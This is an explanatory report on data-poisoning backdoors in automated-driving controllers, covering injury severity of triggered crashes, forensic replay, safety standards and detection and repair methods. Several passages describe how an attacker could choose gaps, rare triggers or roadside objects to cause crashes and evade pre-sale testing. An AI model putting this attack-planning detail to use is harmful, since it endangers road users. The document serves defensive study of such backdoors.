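| Gap | Time to contact | Closing speed | Delta-v with equal masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.2 s | 12 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 5 m | 1.8 s | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 15 m | 3.2 s | 34 km/h | 17 km/h |
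| 30 m | 4.5 s | 48 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 60 m | 6.3 s | 68 km/h | 34 km/h |

If the backdoor is triggered at a short gap, the impact is mild and there is almost no time to intervene. Both suit the attacker in an insurance attack, who sits in the struck car and is unlikely to be badly hurt. An attacker who wants to cause serious injury needs a longer gap, which can make the impact severe but also gives a driver or a separate brake seconds to act.

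Braking too late to prevent the crash still reduces the impact speed. In the motorway case, braking at 8 m/s² starting four seconds after the trigger lowers the closing speed at contact from 48 to 25 km/h.

The trade-off weakens when the lead car brakes hard, because the closing speed grows faster. If the lead car in the motorway case brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower still accelerates at 3 m/s², the cars collide after 2.6 seconds instead of 4.5, at a closing speed of 84 km/h. The delta-v is 42 km/h, and by Wang's curve the risk of a serious injury rises from about 0.5% to 3.3%.

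It also weakens when the cars start at different speeds. A car whose controller holds 90 km/h towards a stationary queue 100 metres away hits the queue four seconds later at that speed, without accelerating. The most dangerous backdoor on a fast road may therefore be one that only stops the car from braking.

At very short gaps, the impact stays fairly mild whatever the two cars do. With a 2-metre gap and equal starting speeds, the closing speed reaches only 23 km/h even if the lead car brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower accelerates at 3 m/s².

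### People at greater risk

When a heavy truck hits a small car from behind, the car undergoes nearly all of the velocity change. If a 36-tonne truck hits a 1.2-tonne car at a closing speed of 48 km/h, the car's delta-v is 47 km/h and the truck's is under 2 km/h. Wang's curve gives a 13% risk of a moderate or worse injury at the car's delta-v, about seven times the risk with equal masses. The true risk could be higher, because crash data often lack a delta-v for collisions with trucks and a truck's high front can crush a car's passenger compartment. According to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026), 5,340 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2024, and 70% of them were in other vehicles.

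Motorcyclists have the same disadvantage in mass and have no seat back or bodywork to protect them. In the motorway case, a motorcycle and rider weighing 250 kg together would have a delta-v of 41 km/h when hit by a 1.5-tonne car, and the rider would probably come off.

Pedestrians near a queue are at risk, for example when they cross between stationary vehicles. A car that hits the last vehicle at 48 km/h pushes it forward at about 24 km/h, which may crush someone against the next one. Because a pedestrian is much lighter than a car, a car that hits them changes their velocity by nearly its full speed. Even at equal delta-v, *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* found a higher risk of moderate or severe brain injury for pedestrians and cyclists than for people in cars.

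*Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, published by NHTSA, gives national totals for deaths and injuries. Of every 100 motorcyclists killed or injured that year, about 7 died, compared with almost 10 for pedestrians and just over 1 for people in passenger cars. These totals cover all types of crash, not only rear-end collisions.

Injury risk also depends on age and sex. In an analysis of crash data up to 2010, NHTSA found that older people are more likely to be injured in a given impact and more likely to die of it. Young women are more easily injured than men of the same age.

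### Secondary collisions

Delta-v describes only one impact, and the struck car may have a second. Suppose the car in the motorway case hits the last vehicle in a queue at the same closing speed of 48 km/h, and the two then slide together into the next vehicle. If all three have the same mass and do not rebound, the middle car first gains 24 km/h and then loses 8 km/h. Its occupants experience a rear impact and then a frontal one, and the first may have thrown them out of position before the second.

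On a fast road, even a gentle first impact can lead to a severe second one. In the cruise-control crash, the backdoored car had just been travelling at 100 km/h. A driver who loses control at that speed may hit a barrier or a tree, and collisions with fixed objects caused over 26% of US road deaths in 2024, according to the National Safety Council. A damaged car may also stop in a live lane. If another car of equal mass then hits it at 90 km/h, the delta-v is 45 km/h and Wang's curve gives a 4.7% risk of serious injury, about 50 times the risk from the first impact.

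The backdoor experiments give little information about these later impacts. Burbano and colleagues counted a crash when the gap between the bumpers reached zero, and did not report what happened to the two cars afterwards. In the two-lane test by Wang and colleagues, traffic behind the crash stopped and stop-and-go waves appeared in the neighbouring lane. No pile-up followed, but the simulated cars were moving slowly. Real drivers on a motorway have less time to react, and some are not looking at the road.

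### One model in a whole fleet

A poisoned dataset affects every car whose controller is tuned or trained with it. If each car encountered the trigger in ordinary traffic once every ten years, a fleet of 500,000 cars of one model would have about 137 backdoor-triggered crashes a day. That is about 3% of the roughly 4,800 rear-end crashes that happen daily in the United States.

If each crash involved three people and was as severe as the motorway case, about 126 people a day would be injured, two of them seriously. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden in a large fleet therefore needs a trigger that ordinary traffic almost never produces.

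How widely a deliberate attack spreads would depend on its trigger. If the trigger is a manoeuvre, the attacker has to drive near each victim, which limits the number of crashes. A fixed object beside the road could activate the backdoor in every car of the affected model that passes within view.

Cars that share a poisoned cruise controller could also amplify one another's errors. If gains multiply from car to car, four or five cars in a row with the poisoned PID controller would enlarge a speed swing about as much as a single car with the poisoned LQR. A manoeuvre too gentle to make the first car crash might then cause a collision farther back, and the cars behind would have to brake for it with the same faulty controller. Burbano and colleagues tested only one backdoored car at a time and left attacks on several victims to future work.

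## How a triggered crash differs from an ordinary software crash

Automated cars have already run into vehicles ahead of them on public roads, with no sign that anyone had tampered with the software. Some misjudged how an unusual vehicle would move, and others didn't slow down as they approached a stopped car. An investigator who suspects a backdoor has to rule out causes like these, and also a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

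### Robotaxis that misjudged the vehicle ahead

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) to NHTSA, the software had detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear half hid the front half. The software predicted that the hidden front half would keep moving forward and that the rear half would follow it, but the bus was slowing down, and the car began to brake too late.

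A software release on 12 January introduced the fault, and 300 vehicles were running that version. Cruise installed a corrected version on all of them two days after the crash and found no other collisions with the same cause. The error occurred only in an unlikely sequence of events, when the car detected both halves of the bus and then lost sight of the front half, and the bus slowed down close ahead within a few seconds.

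The second case involved Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit it. Several minutes later, with the tow truck still moving, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives the cause as a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it never swung into line behind the truck as a towed vehicle normally would.

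Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had passengers. The company began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024.

### Driver assistance and stationary vehicles

The deadlier crashes involved cars with a human supervisor. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 117 km/h and pushed it into a second stationary car, killing the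 drivers of both stationary cars.

Neither Ford braked or sped up. The lack of braking was partly by design. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never recorded as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and braking suddenly for them would endanger traffic behind.

Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off but needed strong combined evidence from the camera and radar. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the system's confidence was too low for it to apply the brakes. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car at night at such a speed.

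The drivers did not step in either. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably using a phone. The stationary cars had been in view for about 12 seconds in San Antonio and about 5 seconds in Philadelphia.

From the outside, these two crashes look just like crashes caused by a backdoor that only stops a car from braking. They differ in that Ford's engineers could explain them from the design, and the same weakness affects any stationary vehicle the car approaches at that speed.

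NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers a much larger group of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. Of the 211, 109 had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and under two seconds in only eight.

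A person supervising the backdoored ring-road car of Wang and colleagues would have had about one second to react. The lead vehicle would have been in plain view the whole time, but the supervisor would have had no reason to intervene until the backdoored car did something wrong.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

When a car suddenly surges forward, the usual human cause is pedal misapplication, in which the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, and may press harder when the car doesn't slow down. In January 2021, NHTSA turned down a petition to investigate sudden acceleration in Tesla cars. It had found pedal misapplication in every crash from the complaints that had recorded data.

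Drivers who press the accelerator by mistake often believe they were braking, so a driver's statement that the car accelerated by itself is weak evidence of a software fault. The car's crash recorder is more useful, because after a pedal error it should show the accelerator pressed and the brake untouched. If a backdoored controller caused the crash, the acceleration should begin while the driver's foot is off the accelerator.

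The order of events matters because a software surge and a driver's pedal error can both happen in one crash. A driver startled by the surge might stamp on the wrong pedal half a second later. If the log stores only the highest pedal position, the crash would then look like the driver's fault.

### How often automated cars hit others from behind

Public figures on rear-end crashes are hard to interpret because they often combine cars that hit the vehicle ahead with cars that were hit from behind. Waymo counted 17 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and estimated that human drivers would have had 26 over the same distance. The difference is not statistically significant. The reduction was much larger for crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 8 counted and 118 expected.

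Human drivers probably caused many of the 17 by running into a Waymo car. Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a larger difference. In research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 91% fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers. Overall, the robotaxis had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Many of those crashes would be too mild to set off an airbag, so both comparisons can be right.

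These results are good evidence that robotaxis rarely run into others in ordinary traffic. But they don't separate crashes by software cause, and a few triggered crashes would barely change the totals.

### What separates the causes

| | Backdoor | Natural software fault | Wrong pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A condition that the attacker chose | A scene that the software handles badly | A driver's slip |
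| Who chooses the moment | The attacker, unless the trigger occurs by chance | Normally nobody | Nobody |
| Does it follow difficulty? | It need not | Often | Only if the driver is confused or hurried |
| Does it recur? | Yes, in cars with the same model, when the trigger recurs | Often, when the scene recurs | Not predictably |
| What complete logs show | A wrong command after correct inputs, or a missing vehicle if the detector has the backdoor | Often a wrong forecast or a late detection | Accelerator pressed, brake untouched |
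| Does a patch based on one crash remove the cause? | Perhaps only near that crash | Often, but not reliably | There is no software fault to patch |

Ordinary software crashes tend to happen in difficult conditions, which is the most useful clue before anyone inspects the software. Cruise had trouble with an articulated bus, Waymo had trouble with a badly towed pickup, and the Ford crashes happened at night. Waymo's later recalls also concern places that are difficult to drive in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* covers driving at speed in freeway construction zones. In November 2026 the company filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

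A backdoored controller can crash in an easy scene. Wang and colleagues' clean controller, for example, coped with the traffic that made their backdoored one crash. Such a crash should make an investigator suspicious, especially if the same car had coped with harder situations all day. However, an attacker who wants the crash to look natural could choose a difficult scene as the trigger, such as one with a lorry carrying an unusual load.

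Recurrence is less useful for distinguishing a triggered crash from an ordinary one. The two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other because they ran the same software and encountered the same unusual sight. Two cars with the same backdoor would also both crash if they encountered the same trigger.

Whether a patch works doesn't reliably distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary fault either, since a fix for an ordinary fault can fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The software could determine that the car was holding up the bus and should move out of its way. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to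 *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

A backdoor adds another way for a patch to fail. Engineers who think the defect is ordinary will probably add examples of the crash to the training data and retrain the controller. That may correct its behaviour at those speeds and distances but not in the rest of the trigger region. The poisoned records will also still be in the dataset, where they can affect the next version.

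### Why mileage does not bound the risk

Suppose a test fleet drives 100 million miles without a crash of this kind. Waymo probably covers that distance in about seven months, going by Understanding AI's estimate. If such crashes happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this to 5% gives λ = 3/n, known as the rule of three. The random rate is therefore at most 3 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence.

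That limits how often ordinary faults can cause a crash. It also constrains an attacker, because a trigger that occurs in traffic more often than that would probably have caused a crash during the test. But an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. If it occurs by chance once in a billion miles and always causes a crash, the 100-million-mile test has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

| Miles without a crash | Highest plausible random rate, per 100 million miles | Chance that the test would have met a one-in-a-billion trigger |
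|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 | 10% |
| 271 million | 1.1 | 24% |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 95% |

The second row is the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It is there for scale, since they have had crashes and nobody has suggested that they contain a backdoor.

Even three billion miles would not settle the matter. The crash rate on the road has two sources:

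$$\lambda = p\,(c + m)$$

Here c is how often the trigger occurs by chance, m is how often someone creates it on purpose, and p is the probability that it then causes a crash. During the test m is zero, so the test miles measure only p × c. After the cars go on sale, m depends on what attackers do, so no amount of earlier driving can provide an estimate of m.

In a fleet of 500,000 cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year, a trigger that appears by chance once every billion miles would cause about six accidental crashes a year, scattered among thousands of others. One person who creates the trigger once a week would add 52 a year if the backdoor works every time.

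The towed pickup in Phoenix is an example of the same gap between the two rates, with no attacker involved. Waymo had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, and the recall report lists only two collisions from this fault, so the rate per mile was tiny. But once that pickup was on the road, two Waymo cars hit it within minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Cruise's fault arrived with a release in January 2023 and caused a crash ten weeks later. Miles driven on earlier versions gave no information about that fault, and the same is true for a backdoor that arrives with an update. In such cases, adding up a company's lifetime mileage gives far too low a limit, even for the random rate, because only the miles since the latest change count.

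Testing the car with the trigger present would measure p directly, but the tester doesn't know what the trigger is, and it may lie well within the range of normal traffic data.

### Accidental triggers and exploited defects

If an innocent driver sets off a backdoor by chance, the controller receives the same measurements as in a deliberate attack, so its log would look the same. Investigators would find a driver with no motive and no link to the manufacturer, and might reasonably attribute the crash to a defect, leaving the backdoor in every car of that model.

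Someone who learns of a defect that nobody planted can use it like a backdoor, choosing when to cause a crash without ever touching the training data. After the first collision in Phoenix, Waymo needed a month to update its whole fleet. During that time, anyone who knew the cause could have towed another pickup at the same angle to trigger another collision.

A driver could exploit ordinary adaptive cruise control in a similar way, because a line of unmodified cars using it can amplify speed changes. The driver could deliberately slow down and speed up in front of the line, hoping that two cars farther back collide.

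Investigators therefore need to determine separately whether someone staged the traffic situation and whether someone altered the controller. Phone records, repeated claims or a suspicious run of braking may show that the situation was staged, but they are not evidence about the controller, and investigators need the software itself to tell whether it was altered.

### Replaying the crash

Investigators can test for a trigger by replaying the inputs logged before the crash on an exact copy of the car's model, and then on a clean model. They need more than the speeds and distances, because some controllers carry over values from earlier moments, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller, and the replay has to start with the right ones.

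| Stored model | Clean model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the wrong command | Brakes | A backdoor, or a natural defect that only the stored model has |
| Repeats the wrong command | Makes the same mistake | A weakness that both share, or tampering that also reached the "clean" model |
| Gives a different command from the one in the log | Either | An incomplete log, a hardware fault or interference with the car itself |

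The published ring-road crash would fall in the first row. In the Cruise crash, if the mistake lay in the program's rule for hidden parts of a vehicle, a model retrained on trustworthy data might have braked late just as the original did.

The comparison is strictly valid only at the start. Once the clean model brakes, its car would be in a different place from the one in the log, so the later logged inputs would no longer apply. Investigators would have to continue in a simulator and assume how the lead vehicle would have responded.

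A clear difference between the models still doesn't prove that someone planted the fault. Two networks trained on the same clean data can behave differently in rare situations because their random starting values differ. If investigators train 20 clean controllers and all of them brake, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that clean training would produce the fault less than 14% of the time. They also chose this situation because the stored model had failed in it, so a natural defect unique to that model would give the same result.

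Testing the stored model on varied inputs would help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary fault. A backdoor becomes more likely if the model misbehaves throughout a small range of inputs that another driver could easily create, and behaves perfectly just outside that range. Finding altered training records that match the range would be far stronger evidence, but this is possible only if the manufacturer kept the data.

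For a poisoned PID or LQR controller, the replay is less informative because no single command looks wrong. Investigators would have to tune the controller again from a trustworthy record and compare the new gains with the old ones. A difference could come from poisoning or from poor tuning.

Replay also depends on what the car recorded, which is often very little. The airbag and driver-monitoring modules in the San Antonio Ford kept data from the last five seconds. In the simulated attack by Burbano and colleagues, the manoeuvre began more than 11 seconds before the crash. A five-second log would show a car catching up with the one ahead and braking too late, but not the first surge that set up the collision. A rule NHTSA adopted in December 2024 extends the standard recording from 5 to 20 seconds for data such as speed and pedal position. Twenty seconds would cover the whole manoeuvre,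 but a replay would also need the distance to the lead vehicle.

If the backdoor is in the detector, the log of detected objects would wrongly show an empty lane, and a clean controller given the same input would accelerate too. Only the original camera or lidar data could show that a vehicle was there. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash saved camera images one second apart, at a resolution too low for investigators to tell whether the stopped car's rear lights were on.

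The BlueCruise module also recorded requests but not whether the car carried them out, so the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received the collision warning. The board now wants NHTSA to require records of when partial automation is available and engaged, what alerts it gives and which faults it detects. Those records would help establish who or what was driving, but a replay would also need the controller's inputs and the exact model version.

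Some triggered crashes would never be investigated. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag going off. The ring-road collision, at a closing speed of 9 km/h, would be far too gentle to set off either. An insurance attack of that kind might only scratch two bumpers, and nobody would have a reason to preserve the software.

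### How the standards divide the problem

Carmakers use separate international standards for different causes of the same crash, and often have separate teams for them.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor, a short circuit or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how well the people involved could avoid that harm. The rating determines how strict the development process has to be.

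ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that do what they were designed to do, but not well enough. The towed pickup is one example, and cruise control that ignores stationary cars at high speed is another. The standard calls a circumstance that exposes such a weakness a "triggering condition". This is easily confused with a backdoor's trigger, but here no one planted the weakness. Engineers look for these conditions through analysis, simulation and road driving, then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

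ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering, covers attacks. Under it, a team lists what an attacker might target, how they could reach it, how much harm would follow and how feasible the attack is. This method works well for data poisoning, but only if the team counts training data and tuning records among the things to protect. A team that thinks mainly of wireless connections and software updates could leave them out.

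ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS stands for publicly available specification), published in December 2024, adapts the two safety standards to vehicle components that use AI. It covers collecting and checking training data, as well as monitoring after the car is on the road. It mainly addresses unintentional errors, such as a dataset with too few night scenes. A poisoned dataset can have excellent coverage of driving conditions and still contain the few records that create a backdoor.

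All four teams could do their jobs properly and still miss a backdoored cruise controller. The functional safety team finds that the hardware works and the program runs as written. The SOTIF team finds no scene in road tests that the controller handles badly, the cybersecurity team has secured the car's network, and the data specialists are satisfied with the range of roads in the dataset.

The functional safety method offers one way around this because it starts from a hazard, such as unwanted acceleration towards the vehicle ahead, before considering its possible causes. If engineers respond with a limit that the car enforces regardless of what the controller commands, that limit will also apply to a poisoned controller.

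## Finding and removing a backdoor before the car is on the road

Before a car goes on sale, its manufacturer can inspect the training records and the finished network, search for the trigger in simulation, or repair a controller it suspects has a backdoor. It can also tune controllers so that poisoned data does little harm. The standard detection tools have mostly failed on driving controllers, partly because researchers developed them for image classifiers. Small controllers allow some much simpler checks, which the studies of these attacks did not try.

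### Poisoned records that look ordinary

By Mahalanobis distance, the insurance trigger that Wang and colleagues designed lay well within the normal data. For a record x, the distance from the average record is:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

Here x lists the two speeds and the gap, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. Gaps and speeds usually rise together, so a short gap at high speed counts as unusual even if each value is common on its own.

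The congestion trigger would also pass this test, because its centre lay at 15.48, below the limit of 26.98 that contains 99% of genuine records. The insurance trigger's centre lay at 8.8.

The published values are probably squared distances. In any dataset, the squared distance from the average record has a mean equal to the number of measurements, here three. If 1% of records lay beyond an unsquared distance of 17.3, their squares alone would bring the mean to three, so an unsquared limit of 26.98 is impossible. Squaring doesn't change the order of the distances, so the comparison comes out the same either way.

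A stricter limit would catch the trigger but lose useful data. If the records followed a normal distribution, about 3% of the genuine ones would lie farther out than the centre of the insurance trigger. A limit set at that centre would discard about 2,600 of the 80,000 genuine records to remove perhaps half of the 800 poisoned ones. Many of the discarded records would probably show short gaps and high closing speeds, the situations where a controller most needs to learn to brake.

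The Mahalanobis test checks only the traffic situation, but a poisoned record pairs an ordinary situation with a wrong command. At the centre of the insurance trigger, the car has to brake at 0.87 m/s² or more to avoid contact, but the poisoned command is to accelerate at 0.66 m/s². A program could flag every record whose command brakes the car much less than needed to avoid contact. Wang and colleagues did not test such a filter. The filter should catch the insurance attack but not the congestion attack, whose poisoned command is to brake unnecessarily. A company that buys a finished controller can't use the filter because the company has no records to check.

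The filter would also miss the poisoning in *BADControl*, where no single record is dangerous. The lane-keeping attack by Burbano and colleagues changed each altered value by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the record. If the largest offset from the lane centre were 1 metre, the change would be at most a millimetre, far less than a camera's error.

### Traces in the trained network

A poisoned record that looks normal may still cause unusual activity inside the network. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, looks for this activity in a hidden layer. Let R(x) be the layer's list of activations for record x, and let v be the direction in which these lists vary most. Each record gets the score:

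$$s(x) = \big((R(x)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

In a backdoored image classifier, poisoned images often have high scores because the network has learned a strong internal signal for the trigger. Wang and colleagues calculated the scores separately for records that command acceleration and records that command braking. In both groups, the poisoned records scored within the range of the genuine ones.

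Activation clustering takes the activations of the last hidden layer and sorts them into two groups. If the data contains poison, one group should consist mainly of poisoned records. The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups separate. For one record it is:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is the record's average distance to its own group, and b is its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups. Wang and colleagues got 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the clean data, although poisoned data should score much higher.

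Both scores are high, so even the clean data divides into two clear groups. The groups may reflect different kinds of traffic, such as closing in on a car and falling behind it. Poisoned records made up only 1% of the total, too few to form one of the two main groups.

Yu and Liu ran both tests on their sequence attack, using 24,000 records, of which 494 were poisoned. Spectral signatures again failed to separate the poisoned records from the clean ones. For some driving decisions, activation clustering labelled nearly all the poisoned records as clean and nearly all the clean ones as poisoned. Yu and Liu explain that an image attack links one poisoned input to one wrong answer, whereas theirs spreads the trigger and the harmful actions over a series of moments. A detector that examines one moment at a time therefore never receives the whole pattern.

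Activations may still be useful if engineers have a reliable sample of clean ones. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied a backdoored agent that plays the Atari game Breakout, with a trigger that blended into the normal game. Existing methods of cleaning the input struggled with the trigger, but the network's activations were distinct whenever it was present. Vyas and colleagues proposed a detector that learns what clean activations look like and flags those that differ. Unlike clustering, it doesn't need the poisoned samples to form a large group. But it can react only once the trigger appears, so a test before the car is sold would find the backdoor only if it happened to produce the trigger.

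Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, looked for traces that remain when the trigger is absent. They argue that a network has to shift its ordinary choices slightly to make room for the hidden behaviour. Their score compares the probability of each possible action with its average in clean runs:

$$\text{BDS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here p is the probability the policy gives to action k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Backdoored Breakout players had more widely spread scores than clean ones, but in a wrestling game between two simulated humanoids, the backdoored scores were unusually concentrated.

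Carmakers would have trouble using this method. It requires runs from a controller they already trust, and its alarm threshold is set so that about one clean run in twenty triggers a false alarm. It also requires action probabilities, but the ring-road network outputs a single acceleration.

### Searching for the trigger in simulation

A simulator lets engineers look for dangerous behaviour directly, without access to the training data. Burbano and colleagues tried this with Acero, a tool that controls one simulated car and searches for manoeuvres that make a second, automated car crash. They ran it 30 times on each backdoored cruise controller, for more than 15 hours per controller. Acero found one crash for the PID controller and none for the LQR controller.

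At every step, Acero simulates the next moment under several combinations of throttle and brake for the attacker's car, and keeps the combination that gives the lowest time to collision between the victim and the middle car ahead of it. Suppose the victim is 15 metres behind the middle car and closing at 1 m/s, so the time to collision is 15 seconds. If the attacker brakes, the middle car slows too, so the victim closes faster and the time falls. Acero rejects acceleration because the middle car would pull away and the time would grow.

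In the published crash, the attacker accelerated away from the victim, then braked again while the victim was still speeding up to close the gap. A search that accepts only steps that make immediate progress would miss this crash, because it would reject the acceleration that lets the victim fall behind.

Judging whole manoeuvres would avoid this problem. If a simulated driver chose once a second whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate, there would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible 11-second manoeuvres. If a simple traffic model took a tenth of a second to run each one, a single processor could try them all in about five hours, and some would be close to the published rhythm. If the driver chose ten times a second, there would be far too many to try them all, so a finer search has to be selective.

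Two methods for reinforcement learning carry out selective searches of this kind. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains a second agent on the reverse of the suspect's reward, so the second agent learns behaviour that makes the suspect do badly. It practises in many randomised environments at once. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for the opponent's actions a₁ to a_T that maximise the suspect's total loss:

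$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(-r_t)\right]$$

Here r is the suspect's reward. The method builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates where each branch leads, and returns more often to promising branches while still trying new ones. Unlike Acero's rule, it can keep a branch that looks harmless at first. It detected more than 99% of backdoors in a contest between simulated humanoids, and in a hard wireless-network test its detection rate was more than 61 percentage points above earlier methods. Its tests did not include driving.

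Yu and Liu doubt that a method like PolicyCleanse would find their trigger, because the second agent is unlikely to make the right series of moves by chance. If the backdoor is precise, the victim drives normally until the last move is complete, so a manoeuvre with three of the four moves right looks no more promising than a random one. In practice backdoors can be less precise, which would help the search. The two-car backdoor, for example, often responded to incomplete versions of its trigger until the attackers trained it not to.

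*Plan2Cleanse* treats any sequence that causes a large enough loss as a trigger. A search for triggers in a driving controller would also need a trusted controller for comparison, to rule out manoeuvres that would cause any car to crash.

### Direct checks for small controllers

Some controllers are simple enough to test almost completely. The single-lane ring controller responds to two speeds and a gap. With speeds up to 10 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, and gaps up to 20 metres in steps of 0.1 metres, there are two million combinations. An ordinary computer could calculate the command for each within minutes and list every case where the car accelerates when it should brake. The list might include mistakes that nobody planted, in situations that were not in the training data, but engineers would want to know about those too.

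This approach doesn't extend to larger networks. The policy that Yu and Liu attacked receives seven numbers for each of up to seven vehicles, and two of the three designs also have a memory. Even with ten possible values for each number, a single moment would have 10⁴⁹ combinations.

Checking single commands won't reveal a backdoor in a PID or LQR controller, because the trigger is a lead vehicle whose speed oscillates at a particular frequency. But these controllers' responses scale with the size of the input, so a test with small speed changes can reveal how the car would respond to large ones. Engineers could have the car follow a lead vehicle whose speed rises and falls by 1 km/h, at a low frequency first and then at higher ones, and measure how much the following car's speed varies. Near the trigger frequency, a gain of 5.2 would turn the 1 km/h variation into about 5 km/h. Testing 20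 frequencies for two minutes each would take 40 minutes.

Engineers need to run the test on the real car or on a model built from trustworthy data. If they calculated the gain from the poisoned record, the controller might look well tuned because it fits the record's inaccurate description of the car.

### Repairing a suspect controller

Fine-tuning, which means training the network further on clean data, may not remove a backdoor if its trigger is rare. Clean data would then contain few examples that correct the network's response to the trigger.

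Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, since some of them may serve only the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not test fine-pruning on their controller, and they cite evidence that it makes image classifiers less accurate. In a car, the neurons that stay inactive in ordinary traffic may include those for emergency braking, so engineers would have to test the pruned controller in dangerous situations as well as routine ones.

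BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Researchers disagree about which triggers these methods can handle. *Plan2Cleanse* lists both methods as able to handle triggers made of another agent's actions. But Chen and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on BIRD, considered existing defences for reinforcement learning unsuitable for their two-car attack because those defences assume the trigger is a fixed patch. Yu and colleagues add that both methods look for unusually low rewards, which an attacker can avoid by designing a backdoor that leaves rewards normal.

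| Method | Needs the network's weights | Needs clean data or runs | How it removes the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Retraining |
| SHINE | Yes | No | Retraining |
| *PolicyCleanse* | Yes | No | Retraining |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | No | No, but needs a simulator | Replaces actions during use |
| *BehaviorGuard* | No, but needs action probabilities | Yes | Replaces actions during use |

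A 2022 method by Bharti and colleagues, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, filters the input instead. The filter keeps only the kinds of variation found in clean inputs, so it can erase a patch that never occurs naturally. It would probably not help against the insurance attack, because speeds and gaps vary in ordinary traffic, and a filter that removed that variation would remove the information the controller needs to drive.

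### Adding noise to the inputs

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried to disable the ring-road backdoor by blurring what the controller receives. Their method, based on randomised smoothing, adds random errors to the inputs many times and averages the resulting commands:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)}\big[M(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

M is the suspect controller, F is the smoothed one, and Σ sets how large the random errors ε are for each measurement.

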